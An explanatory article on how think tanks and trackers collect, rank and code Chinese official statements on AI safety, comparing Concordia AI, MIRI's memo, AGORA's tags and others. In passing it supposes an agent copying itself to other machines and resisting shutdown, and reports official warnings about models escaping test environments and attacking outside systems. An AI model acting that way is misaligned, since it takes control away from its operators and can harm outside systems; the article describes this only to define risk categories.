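# How outside organisations track and classify Chinese official statements on AI safety

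## What counts as a Chinese official statement on AI safety?

Research groups and think tanks outside the Chinese government collect what Chinese leaders, ministries and standards bodies say and write about the risks of artificial intelligence. They label each text by speaker and kind of risk, and use the results to judge the government's views. An official statement is a speech, plan, law, standard, white paper or diplomatic text from a party or state body, or from a person speaking for one. Chinese think tanks, laboratories and scholars with government ties form a separate group, state-affiliated sources, because their statements do not commit the government. The boundaries of the subject are also unclear, because the Chinese word 安全 (anquan) covers both "safety" and "security".

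### Why outsiders study official speech

Much Chinese policymaking happens behind closed doors. Until recently Xi Jinping, who heads both the Communist Party and the state, said most about AI in study sessions of the Politburo, the party's leadership body. Outsiders saw only summaries of those sessions, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of specialists. Private contacts don't do much to settle what officials think either. In May 2026 Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that people who deal with the Chinese bureaucracy disagreed about its reaction to Mythos, an American model with strong hacking abilities. Some heard officials play it down as one more cyber problem, and others thought the officials were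 shaken. When Sheehan attributes a worry to senior party officials in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, he adds "as best as we can tell".

Mokry (2022), writing on China's foreign policy statements, cites a foreign ministry translator's account that officials weigh every word repeatedly before a text is final. A new phrase in a published text is therefore unlikely to be an accident, but the text alone rarely shows why the drafters chose it.

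Foreign readers can draw very different conclusions from Chinese official statements made a day apart. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the advance of their models. Two days later the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The next day Guo urged countries to strengthen safeguards promptly and stop AI from "getting out of control". Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* presented Guo's first remark as China echoing Donald Trump, who calls AI risk a hoax. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) was based on the second.

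People use such readings to argue about whether other countries should compete or negotiate with China. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks addressing the risks will require cooperation but sees little willingness in China to make and keep robust safety commitments. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue between scientists but warns that the party's political goals constrain what Chinese companies and researchers can do. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of a race has distorted the debate in both countries. All three positions depend partly on what the Chinese state is thought to want, and most of the public evidence for that comes from official texts.

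### Who speaks, and with what authority

Analysts were ranking Chinese sources by authority long before AI became a topic. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) describes former CIA China analyst Alice Miller's rule that a comment's authority depends on its issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy. Miller sorted state media into authoritative, quasi-authoritative and non-authoritative sources. An editorial in *People's Daily* represents the party's Central Committee, but one in *Global Times*, a commercial newspaper from the same publisher, does not represent any higher body, however official it sounds. In September 2026, Mint reported a *Global Times* editorial attacking Amodei's motives alongside the foreign ministry's reply. Under Miller's rule, only the ministry's reply is an official position.

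The rule gives a rough ranking of statements on AI safety, with those from Xi and the central party bodies at the top. China Focus notes that the General Secretary has the final say in every policy area. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the report that the General Secretary delivers to the Party Congress every five years as arguably the most authoritative document in the system. Resolutions of the Central Committee's plenary meetings also rank very high. In July 2024 one such meeting, the Third Plenum, called for an oversight system for AI safety. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk given later that year, Kwan Yee Ng counts this call among the strongest public signals of concern among top leaders, partly because official study materials co-edited by Xi place AI safety alongside biological security and natural disasters. In July 2026 Xi spoke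 of "loss of control" (失控) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Arcesati believes was his first known mention of that risk for AI in particular.

The Premier ranks below the party leadership and heads the State Council, China's central government. Premier Li Qiang opened the same conference in 2025, according to the *World AI Conference Recap* by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and governance. An official's position is an imperfect guide to their influence, though. China Focus reports that observers believed Li's predecessor had little say in foreign policy.

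Ministries and agencies come next. The most important for AI is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and AI services, which led the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Its director is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, which ties AI regulation to the control of information, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) observe that the order of signatures on a major regulation partly reflects bureaucratic influence. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planner, signed the 2023 generative AI rules second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies.

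A statement's tone is a poor guide to its official status. In March 2026 the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, issued an official statement titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which gave advice on the AI agent program OpenClaw. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes it alongside drier warnings from the national cybersecurity emergency team.

The foreign ministry and China's mission to the United Nations speak for the country abroad, but Asia Society's analysts judge that the ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the bodies that run AI policy at home. Guo's remarks are therefore good evidence of China's diplomatic position but much weaker evidence of what the CAC will require from a company.

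TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, ranks lower again. It turns the CAC's rules into technical documents on how developers can comply, and it writes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding list of AI risks and countermeasures. Sources credit the Framework's third version to different bodies. The cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) names the committee, and the preface says it worked under the CAC's guidance. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists a CAC data centre among the bodies that helped draft it. Mint, relying on Bloomberg, credited "Beijing's cyberspace regulator", while an editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credited "the Chinese government". A tracker who copies the speaker from press coverage could file the same document at three different ranks.

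State-affiliated sources fall outside this order. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank inside the industry ministry. It cannot make law, but it has practical weight with industry. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) describes CAICT's Fangsheng platform, which tests AI systems for, among other things, violent content, gender bias and "appeals for rights" by the system itself. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT has invited companies to register for this year's tests.

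The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is harder to classify. It appeared in Paris in February 2025 as China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes set up by Britain, the United States and others. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it is a network of existing institutions, including CAICT, with a phone number and address at Tsinghua University. Its main job is to represent China in international discussions, and it does not test models itself. Its leaders say that the government supports it. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish its exact relationship with the government.

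One person's statements can fall into different categories. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor in the CnAISDA group, chaired the science ministry's advisory body that published ethical norms in 2021 calling for AI to remain under human control. Xue has also signed statements on extreme AI risk alongside Western scientists. The norms count as official because they came out under a ministry, while the signatures count as one scholar's opinion. Since classification depends on the capacity in which a person speaks, trackers have to record it for each text.

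### Binding force and political rank

Ng sorts Chinese AI policy into layers by binding force, from regulations that companies or officials have a legal duty to follow down to voluntary standards. A text's place on this scale often differs from its political rank, which is how high its issuer stands in the hierarchy.

| Type of text | Example | Political rank | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party resolution | Third Plenum, 2024 | Highest | None by itself |
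| Leader's speech | Xi at the World AI Conference, 2026 | Highest | None |
| National law | Cybersecurity Law | High | Binding |
| State Council plan | New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 | High | Directs officials; creates no direct duties for companies |
| Ministry-level rule | Generative AI measures, 2023 | Middle | Binding |
| Spokesperson's remark | Guo Jiakun, September 2026 | Middle | None |
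| Mandatory standard | AI agent safety standard, in drafting in 2026 | Lower | Binding once in force |
| Voluntary standard or framework | AI Safety Governance Framework | Lower | None |
| Expert commentary | A CnAISDA scholar's speech | Outside the ranking | None |

No company can be fined for contradicting Xi's speech, but ministries may spend the following year writing rules in response to it. Conversely, the CAC's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms are law, but Singer and Sheehan consider some provisions, such as the duty to "actively transmit positive energy", too vague to enforce.

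One sequence of TC260 documents shows why a tracker needs both scales. In February 2024 the committee published a technical document on generative AI safety that advised providers to watch for long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons. It then began turning the document into a national standard, which has more authority, but the first draft, in May, did not specify those risks. In September the committee discussed frontier risks at length in the first version of the Framework, which is non-binding. Ng thought it was unclear whether the final standard would include them. Someone who only counted documents would find the risks in two of the three and miss that they were absent from the most authoritative one.

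### Misuse and loss of control

Two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control, recur in this literature. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, as when a criminal has a model write software that locks a hospital's computers and then demands a ransom. Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways people can no longer direct or stop, whether or not anyone intends harm. For example, an agent assigned to tidy a company's servers might copy itself to machines elsewhere and keep running after its operators try to shut it down.

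Officials have voiced specific concerns about the second kind. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for vigilance about frontier models that bypass their test environments and attack real outside systems, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. But Chinese texts use 失控 in several senses, and the related term "controllable" (可控) can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, as Arcesati notes. English usage is not settled either. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed existing definitions and proposed three grades of its own.

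### How the rules of counting shape the count

To draw findings from a collection of texts, researchers need a coding scheme, which is a written set of categories with rules for assigning texts to them. They also need a unit of analysis, the piece of text that receives a label, which may be a sentence, a paragraph, a speech or a whole document. If researchers count documents, one sentence from Xi about loss of control and a long think-tank report on the same subject each add one to the total. If they count paragraphs, the report may add fifty, while Xi's sentence still adds one.

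The choice of speakers can matter as much. Suppose a researcher counts documents that warn about loss of control in two successive years. State bodies publish four each year, while state-affiliated think tanks publish three in the first year and eighteen in the second, perhaps because a ministry has increased their research budget. The count stays at four if the researcher includes only state bodies, but rises from seven to twenty-two if the researcher also includes think tanks. The researcher could then report that "official warnings" had more than tripled, even though state bodies published no more of them than before.

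Trackers should collect think-tank reports as well as official statements, and publish separate totals for each. Singer and colleagues describe academics as a main channel through which policy ideas reach Chinese leaders, so a surge in expert concern might come before a change in official language.

The researcher must also decide what counts as a warning. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledges that artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, could escape human control, but ranks the risk as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considers the danger unlikely in the near term. A scheme that records only whether a text mentions loss of control would classify this report as a warning, while one that also records urgency could treat it as evidence that the think tank is not very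 worried yet.

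## Who tracks these statements, and how do they choose them?

The groups and individuals who collect Chinese statements on AI safety include a social enterprise in Beijing, an American institute that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI, and a professor whose readers vote on what to translate. Nearly all use their own judgement to choose texts. Some explain part of their reasoning, which lets readers work out what the collection is likely to miss.

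### What Concordia AI collects

Concordia AI runs the most extensive of these efforts. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes it as based in Beijing and Singapore. Its first *State of AI Safety in China* report came out in October 2023 and was about 160 pages long. The executive summary, reproduced in the forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), lists six areas: domestic governance, international governance, technical research, expert views, companies' self-governance and public opinion. A second edition followed in May 2024. The latest, from July 2026, covers the twelve months to June 2026.

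Concordia timed its first report deliberately. In the summer of 2023, British policymakers and experts were debating whether to invite China to the first global AI Safety Summit, and Concordia staff told Carnegie Council that this made an English-language report especially important. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, then shared the report with other attendees at the summit.

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) covers "frontier AI risks", meaning dangers from the most capable general models and from narrow systems in hazardous fields such as bioengineering. It includes cyberattacks that people carry out with AI, but leaves out autonomous weapons and most of what English speakers call AI security, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft. Because 安全 means both safety and security, a single document can be only partly in scope. For example, the Ministry of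 State Security's writings on AI are mostly about security, but Concordia records them because they also discuss AI cyberattacks and data poisoning, which Concordia counts as safety.

Political censorship is outside this focus too. Concordia notes when a standard is mainly about banned content, then covers whatever it contains on frontier risks. China Media Project starts with censorship instead. It uses a set of standards that the CAC released in March 2025 to illustrate its view that parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". A tracker based on that view would focus on content control, and could give a very different impression of the same agencies while still describing them accurately.

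The newsletter follows events more closely than the reports do. In Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* (2023), the editors said they would concentrate on extreme risks from frontier models and publish about every two weeks, but they didn't keep to that schedule. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) was a long issue covering three months, delayed partly by the organisation's work on the Paris AI summit, and announced plans for a monthly schedule. The pace had picked up again by autumn 2026, when Concordia AI's archive lists four issues between 10 September and 29 October. The number of items per issue therefore depends on the editors' workload as well as the output of Chinese officials.

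Most items follow a fixed form. The editors explain who issued a text and what led up to it under "Background", summarise it under "Content", and give their own reading under "Implications". The spring 2026 item on CAICT's new safety benchmark is typical. Its summary lists the added tests, including those for deception and loss of control. The editors then call the change significant but point out that CAICT's published results had narrowed during 2025, and that the tests announced for early 2026 covered only some of the new risks. A reader who distrusts Concordia AI's judgement can skip "Implications" and still use the rest. But the fixed form doesn't make items countable, because all three parts are free prose.

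Concordia also runs Chinese Perspectives on AI, a website of translations that it launched along with the newsletter. The website contains writings on AI risk by Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and by others whom Concordia considers leading thinkers. These are scholars' views, so they should be counted separately from official statements.

### Written rules for papers, judgement for statements

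A companion website came out with the 2026 report. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), the notes to a podcast episode, describes it as a way to explore Concordia's database of Chinese safety papers and research groups. That description doesn't mention a database of official statements.

Concordia includes a paper in that database if Chinese authors contributed substantially and if it studies frontier models, which in practice means large models or AI for scientific research. It then assigns the paper to one of four research directions: alignment (making a system's behaviour beneficial), robustness (resisting attacks and other disturbances), systemic safety (wider problems such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes) or monitoring. Monitoring covers all remaining papers and is divided into evaluations, interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model)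 and other work. Concordia counts a research group as "key" if one of its members is among the last two or three authors on at least three qualifying papers.

With rules this clear, readers can see when a count changes because the rule changed. Concordia AI listed thirteen notable research groups in October 2023 and eleven the following May, and explained that it had made its criteria stricter in between. *AI Safety in China* (2025), Concordia AI's review of the previous year, lists 24 groups as of December 2024. The database then covered about twenty months of papers instead of thirteen months. If the three-paper test applies to the whole period, some groups would have qualified only because they had more time to publish.

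Growth figures also depend on the starting point. The Cognitive Revolution reports a more than tenfold rise, from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 by mid-2026. Concordia's own review put the 2023 figure at about seven a month, which would make the rise roughly eightfold.

Much less information is available for statements. Concordia keeps a running list of governance documents and sorts policy into layers: national guidance, regulations, ethics rules, voluntary standards and local measures. For expert opinion, its review of 2024 drew on major AI conferences, international dialogues, state media and CAICT publications, which the editors chose for their prominence and influence on policy. Within those sources, they concentrated on experts who had expressed concern about frontier risks, and they acknowledged that other views exist. This is a sensible way to learn what those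 experts are worried about, but it can't show what share of all experts are worried, because these experts were selected for having expressed concern.

The closest thing to a coding scheme is in that review's footnotes, where Concordia explains how it counted conference sessions. It counted a session as being about AI if the title contained a word such as "AI", "Intelligent", "Large Model" or "Robot", and as being about safety or governance if the title also contained a word such as "Safety", "Governance", "Law", "Trustworthy" or "Ethics". At the World AI Conference, where it counted every session as being about AI, the number about safety or governance rose from 10 of 133 (about 8%) in 2023 to 15 of 107 (about 14%) in 2024.

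This rule is easy to apply but quite crude. A session on AI and copyright law would count. Two sessions at another conference, the Zhongguancun Forum, included some discussion of safety but didn't count because their titles didn't indicate this. Concordia gives the words in both lists only as examples, so a second coder couldn't be sure of reproducing the totals. One session at the 2024 World AI Conference was Concordia's own Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum, which qualifies by its title.

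Concordia has no fixed labels, so its descriptions of the same thing vary. In May 2024 it called TC260's February technical document on generative AI a national standard, an error the later review corrected. It variously describes CAICT as a "government-affiliated think tank", a "non-state public institution" and a "state-backed" testing institution. The 2024 report's section on national security officials and organisations cites an engineer at a committee of the Central Military Commission who wrote that loss of control could threaten humanity's existence. A codebook would need a rule for whether an engineer's article counts as an official statement. A researcher who wanted to count official warnings from Concordia's publications would need to reclassify every item.

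### How independent a tracker in Beijing can be

Concordia AI says it is independent and has no affiliation with or funding from any government or political group. In the 2024 report, it disclosed consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and said none of this business was related to the report.

Concordia also takes part in the field it records. It was selected as deputy chief expert of the safety committee at the AI Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee and Concordia's newsletter covers. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published its risk mitigation strategy with Concordia. The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety and spoke at Concordia's forum in July 2026. The lab also accounts for about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database,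 according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*.

Chinese law leaves such an organisation few other ways to operate. According to ChinaTalk, the Charity Law of 2016 puts charitable work under Communist Party leadership. A second law from that year requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the oversight of the public-security authorities. In the years that followed, many Chinese nonprofits went from raising 80–90% of their money abroad to raising 80–90% of it at home. Even if the government fully accepted the case for AI safety, it would probably not let foreign money flow to Chinese organisations on a large scale, according to ChinaTalk. A group that wants to stay in Beijing and follow policy up close has a lot to lose if officials come to see it as hostile.

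Concordia also has its own point of view. Promoting international cooperation is one of its three main areas of work, and Brian Tse argued against the idea that China doesn't care about AI safety in a *Time* article, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* Journalists come to Concordia for interpretation. The Standard, for example, quotes Tse's view that China's planned mandatory standard for AI agents would be the first of its kind in the world.

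But Concordia publishes plenty that is hard to reconcile with that argument. The 2024 report found that top leaders were promoting both development and safety "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues". A later Concordia newsletter noted that China's arms control white paper mentioned the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but not other weapons risks or cyber misuse. Concordia also runs a public site, in Chinese and English, that scores 47 models for capability and safety. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, found that the site, like an American tester, rates Chinese models' safeguards below those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He saw no sign that publishing this had caused Concordia trouble.

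None of this proves that Concordia writes freely, but it suggests that any problem is more likely to be omission than misreporting. Misreporting a public document would be risky because anyone who reads Chinese can check it, while leaving a subject out is much safer. Concordia's stated reason for saying little about censorship or military AI is its focus on frontier risks, and an outsider can't tell whether it would have chosen the same focus if it were based in London. Concordia is therefore a good source for what a text says, but readers should compare it with trackers that work elsewhere and have different aims to judge the overall balance of official opinion.

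### MIRI's list of promising signals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in California, campaigns for an international agreement to stop the development of AI that surpasses humans. Its short memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is in effect a reply to the common objection that China would never join. The memo collects quotations that MIRI says demonstrate a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". MIRI chose statements that support this claim and did not label them by authority, audience or type of risk.

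MIRI issued versions in April, July and October 2026. Ten entries appear in all three:

- a speech at Davos by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang
- Xi's agreement with Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons
- a speech to the UN Security Council by China's ambassador, Zhang Jun
- Premier Li Qiang's call for a global governance framework
- the foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative
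- the Bletchley Declaration, which China and other countries signed at the 2023 summit in Britain
- the founding and views of CnAISDA
- two entries on Yi Zeng
- an article by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University

The April version also included an extract from *The Economist*. In July MIRI removed the extract and added Xi's speech at the World AI Conference and a panel featuring Yi Zeng, Xue Lan and the American senator Bernie Sanders. In October MIRI added TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0.

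| Version | Entries | Officials and state bodies | Scholars and CnAISDA | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| July 2026 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| October 2026 | 13 | 8 | 5 | 0 |

These totals include CnAISDA among the scholars because its exact relationship with the government is unclear. MIRI calls it "China's own AI safety institute", and a reader who accepted that description would count nine official entries in October. The scholarly side is also narrower than it looks, because Yi Zeng features in four of the thirteen entries, including the one on CnAISDA.

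Some of the edits made the memo more careful. In July, MIRI introduced Xi's words by saying he had warned that AI could escape human control. In October, it kept only the quotation, which is safer because 失控 has several senses. It also corrected the date of CnAISDA's founding from June to February 2025.

Dropping the *Economist* extract removed the memo's only reference to the Third Plenum's call for AI safety oversight, which outranks almost everything else on the list. The extract was second-hand, so replacing it with a primary source would have been an improvement. Most of the remaining official entries are diplomatic texts or speeches to international audiences. The main exception, TC260's framework, is voluntary.

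MIRI also selects within texts, as its treatment of Zhang Jun's speech shows. MIRI and Concordia AI, which covered the speech in its first newsletter, both quote the ambassador's wish that people should be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Concordia AI also reports that Zhang accused a "certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing others' development, a standard criticism of the United States. MIRI leaves this out, so its readers don't learn that Zhang, while calling for rules on AI, also criticised the country that would have to agree to them.

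A list like this is good evidence that something has happened at least once. If a senator says that no Chinese leader has ever raised the loss of control of AI, Xi's speech refutes this. But the memo opens with a stronger claim, that China has "consistently" signalled willingness since at least 2017. For the 2017 date, it cites that year's national AI plan in a footnote, and none of the statements it lists dates from before 2023. More fundamentally, a claim of consistency covers all the statements, including those that MIRI left out.

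Suppose that Chinese officials comment on AI governance 200 times in a year. An editor looking for promising signals could fill a memo with twelve comments that favour coordination, and the memo would look much the same whether officials had made twelve such comments or 120. The reader can't tell from the list what proportion of all the comments favour coordination. The increase from six official entries to eight also doesn't show that officials have become more concerned, since MIRI decides how long to search and when to stop.

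A sceptic could compile an equally accurate list supporting the opposite conclusion. It could include the foreign ministry's complaint about fear-mongering in September 2026, a month before MIRI's latest update, and an essay by the science minister, Yin Hejun, who wrote that "development is the greatest security". In the same essay, Yin also called for equal emphasis on development and governance and for more international cooperation, which would suit MIRI's list. Concordia AI reported both these calls and the line about development.

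### Searches and keyword counts

For an early study of what Chinese sources say about extreme risks, Wasil and Durgin (2024) searched for 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, and followed the results to related terms. They didn't start from a list of officials or a thesis about cooperation, and they say their method wasn't systematic or comprehensive. They discuss scholars and policymakers together under themes such as safety and security, and illustrate each general finding with quotations, putting the important phrases in bold.

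People who write about artificial general intelligence are already thinking about very advanced systems, so a search for that term will turn up a lot of concern about intelligence explosions and little of what an ordinary regulator writes. It also can't show when an official document leaves the subject out. The government's annual work report for 2024, one of the main statements of its priorities, didn't mention general AI or large models. Concordia noticed the omission because it reads that report every year, but a search for the term would not have returned the report.

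The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin counts policy documents that mention AI. If the researchers fix the collection of documents and the keywords in advance, such a count is easier to repeat than a search that branches out from term to term. But it measures how far AI has spread through Chinese policy, and a mention may have nothing to do with safety. For example, the 2024 work report would count because it launched an "AI+" initiative to spread AI applications.

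Another way to choose texts is by audience. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects scientists' remarks mostly from Chinese-language platforms, and many are speeches at events in China that weren't promoted in English. This approach is meant to address the suspicion that Chinese talk of AI risk is a show for foreigners. It provides fairly strong evidence against that suspicion for scientists, but not for officials. Testing officials the same way would mean collecting only what they tell domestic audiences, which would exclude most of the official statements in MIRI's collection.

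### Translators and analysts

DigiChina at Stanford and the Interpret project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies translate Chinese documents and publish expert commentary on them. The advantage is that readers get the whole text, including the parts a campaigner would cut. Matt Sheehan published a full translation of Xi's July 2026 speech, with 29 footnotes, on the day of the speech. Editors choose which documents to translate, and they presumably favour important or surprising texts over routine ones.

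ChinAI's subscribers choose what it translates. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers several articles in one issue and translates the winner of a vote in the next. *ChinAI #343* describes ChinAI as a "(sometimes) weekly" set of translations, supported by voluntary payments from readers. That issue also covered a CAICT report on AI safety, and *ChinAI #351* (Ding, 2026) introduces a text on CAICT's safety tests that won the vote. Both are state-affiliated sources. Their appearance is some evidence of what ChinAI's readers find interesting, but it doesn't measure how much the government publishes on the subject.

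Other newsletters rely on one writer's judgement of what matters. *AI Under Heaven—01*, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) launched in July 2026, uses primary sources to follow how China uses AI to pursue its national strategies. Its author promises to cover developments "that I think are important". The Safe AI Forum publishes a China AI Bulletin. It also helps produce some of the material that other trackers record, because it supports the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which issue joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists.

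Trivium China, a consultancy, reads official statements for shifts in tone. After Beijing brushed off Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development, Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* argued that the response only looked dismissive. Kendra Schaefer, the consultancy's head of technology policy research, believes that China takes the risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem, and that foreign readers had overlooked how much regulation China was already planning. This kind of reading draws on knowledge that a keyword count would miss, but another experienced analyst could read the same remarks differently, and no written rule exists for deciding between them.

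These organisations also use one another's work. Concordia led DigiChina's translation of a draft AI law written by scholars. MIRI cites DigiChina for the 2017 plan and Concordia's translation site for an interview with Yi Zeng. Three trackers that include the same quotation may therefore not have found it independently.

None of these trackers appears to publish a full codebook for statements, with definitions of each category and rules for unclear cases. Searches for Concordia's codebook found only its rules for papers and conference sessions. Georgetown University's AGORA archive tags texts by risk, but it collects laws and policies, so it leaves out most speeches and spokespeople's remarks.

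| Tracker | What it collects | How it selects | Labels | Updates | Who runs it, and what they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Safety in China* | Policy, diplomacy, research, expert views | Frontier risks; editors' judgement | Subject areas and policy layers | Editions since 2023, latest July 2026 | Concordia AI; international cooperation on safety |
| Concordia newsletter | Recent statements, policies and papers | Mainly extreme risks; editors' judgement | Background, Content, Implications | From two-weekly to quarterly | As above |
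| Concordia database and website | Papers and research groups | Written inclusion rules | Research directions | Periodic | As above |
| Chinese Perspectives on AI | Translated expert writing | Thinkers Concordia considers leading | By author | Periodic | As above |
| *Promising Signals* memo | Quotations from officials and scholars | Must favour coordination | None | Three versions in 2026 | MIRI; an international halt to superhuman AI |
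| Wasil and Durgin | Quotations from scholars and policymakers | Search outward from "artificial general intelligence" | Themes | Once, in 2024 | Two researchers; to map views on extreme risks |
| DigiChina and Interpret | Full translations | Editors' judgement | Expert commentary | Irregular | Stanford and CSIS; to inform English-language readers |
| ChinAI | Translated articles and reports | Readers' vote | None | Weekly at most | Ding; to share Chinese writing on AI |
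| *AI Under Heaven* | Chinese primary sources | Author's judgement | None | Since July 2026 | ASPI; to follow China's strategic use of AI |
| Trivium commentary | Official and media reactions | Analysts' judgement | Tone, in prose | As events arise | Trivium China; to advise clients |
| MERICS counts | Policy documents that mention AI | Keyword | Totals | With individual studies | MERICS; to inform European debate on China |

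## Which categories are used to sort statements by risk?

Researchers who sort Chinese texts on AI mostly use categories built for other purposes. Editors at Georgetown University designed the tags of the AGORA archive for laws and policies, most of them American. A team comparing China with the United States adapted those tags to find topics that diplomats could discuss. The AIR 2024 taxonomy was developed to test AI models, and TC260 wrote its own classes to organise countermeasures. None of these schemes begins by separating misuse from loss of control, so a plain warning about one can be filed under a heading that covers both, or even under a heading named after the other.

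### Tags for faults in AI systems

AGORA sorts documents using 77 tags in five groups. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, defines "risk factors" as characteristics that make an AI system more likely to cause harm, such as bias or poor security. "Harms" are the consequences, such as injury or financial loss. "Governance strategies" are the document's responses, such as requiring tests or setting up a new body. The other two groups cover incentives for compliance, such as fines, and sectors, such as transport. A law that bans employers from using hiring software without a yearly bias audit would get a risk-factor tag for bias and a strategy tag for evaluation.

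The scheme suits hiring software, where the fault lies in the software, better than it suits misuse. Its risk factors, which Arnold and colleagues adapted from a framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe faults in a system. If a terrorist gets a chatbot to explain how to make a chemical weapon, the harm is easy to tag, but there may be no obvious risk factor to choose, because the chatbot could have been accurate, unbiased and secure while doing exactly what its user asked.

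The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the dataset describes how documents are tagged. A screener checks that a document directly and substantively addresses AI, then usually divides it into segments. A language model drafts summaries, but people tag each segment using a codebook with definitions, examples and keywords. They tag only what is stated or clearly implied in "operative" text, meaning text with practical effect. A second person, the validator, then reads the whole document and discusses any disagreements with the person who tagged it. In an early test on 21 documents, separate pairs of editors generally agreed, though much more on some tags than on others.

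AGORA's record of TC260 (2024), the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, has tags for 10 risk factors and 18 governance strategies. The median AGORA document had eight tags of all kinds in May 2024. According to a notice on the record, a second editor has yet to review the tags. The short summary, also unreviewed, mentions a people-centred approach and cooperation among stakeholders, but omits the Framework's discussion of weapons of mass destruction and AI that tries to seize control from humans.

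The number of tags doesn't show this either. AGORA also holds *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), a proposal that is largely a plan for developing and supervising an industry and deals at length with computing infrastructure, industrial policy and users' rights. It has 27 strategies and 10 risk-factor tags, the same number of risk-factor tags as the previous text, which is a catalogue of dangers.

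AGORA's status labels can mislead as well. Editors mark each document as proposed, enacted or defunct, and "enacted" means that an authority has approved and finalised it. They mark the Framework as enacted, although it is voluntary. A search for binding Chinese rules that filters for enacted documents will therefore include the Framework, and it will exclude the scholars' draft, which is marked as proposed.

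In July 2024, 140 of AGORA's 168 fully tagged documents were US federal laws and regulations or parts of them. The archive has kept growing. Its editors published version 1.30.0 of the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) in June 2026 and plan to add more Chinese central government documents. The Observatory's *Documentation* for the search tool says that the relatively few Chinese texts can serve as case studies but can't support broad conclusions about Chinese AI governance, so AGORA's codebook is more useful than its totals to people studying China.

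### Adding a category for dangerous capabilities

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) applied that codebook to 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, which researchers fluent in both languages read in the original. They collected the documents in April 2024 and finished the analysis by June.

The team took government texts from the Digital Policy Alert database and Concordia AI's 2023 report, so Concordia's judgement about what matters influenced the study. It mainly sought documents from 2023 or later, but went back to 2021 where material was short and kept some older rules that still shape policy, such as those on recommendation algorithms. It left out local policies, court decisions, think-tank reports and international declarations because it wanted to know what each country tells its domestic audience.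 It made an exception for two Chinese proposals for an AI law, and added company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models.

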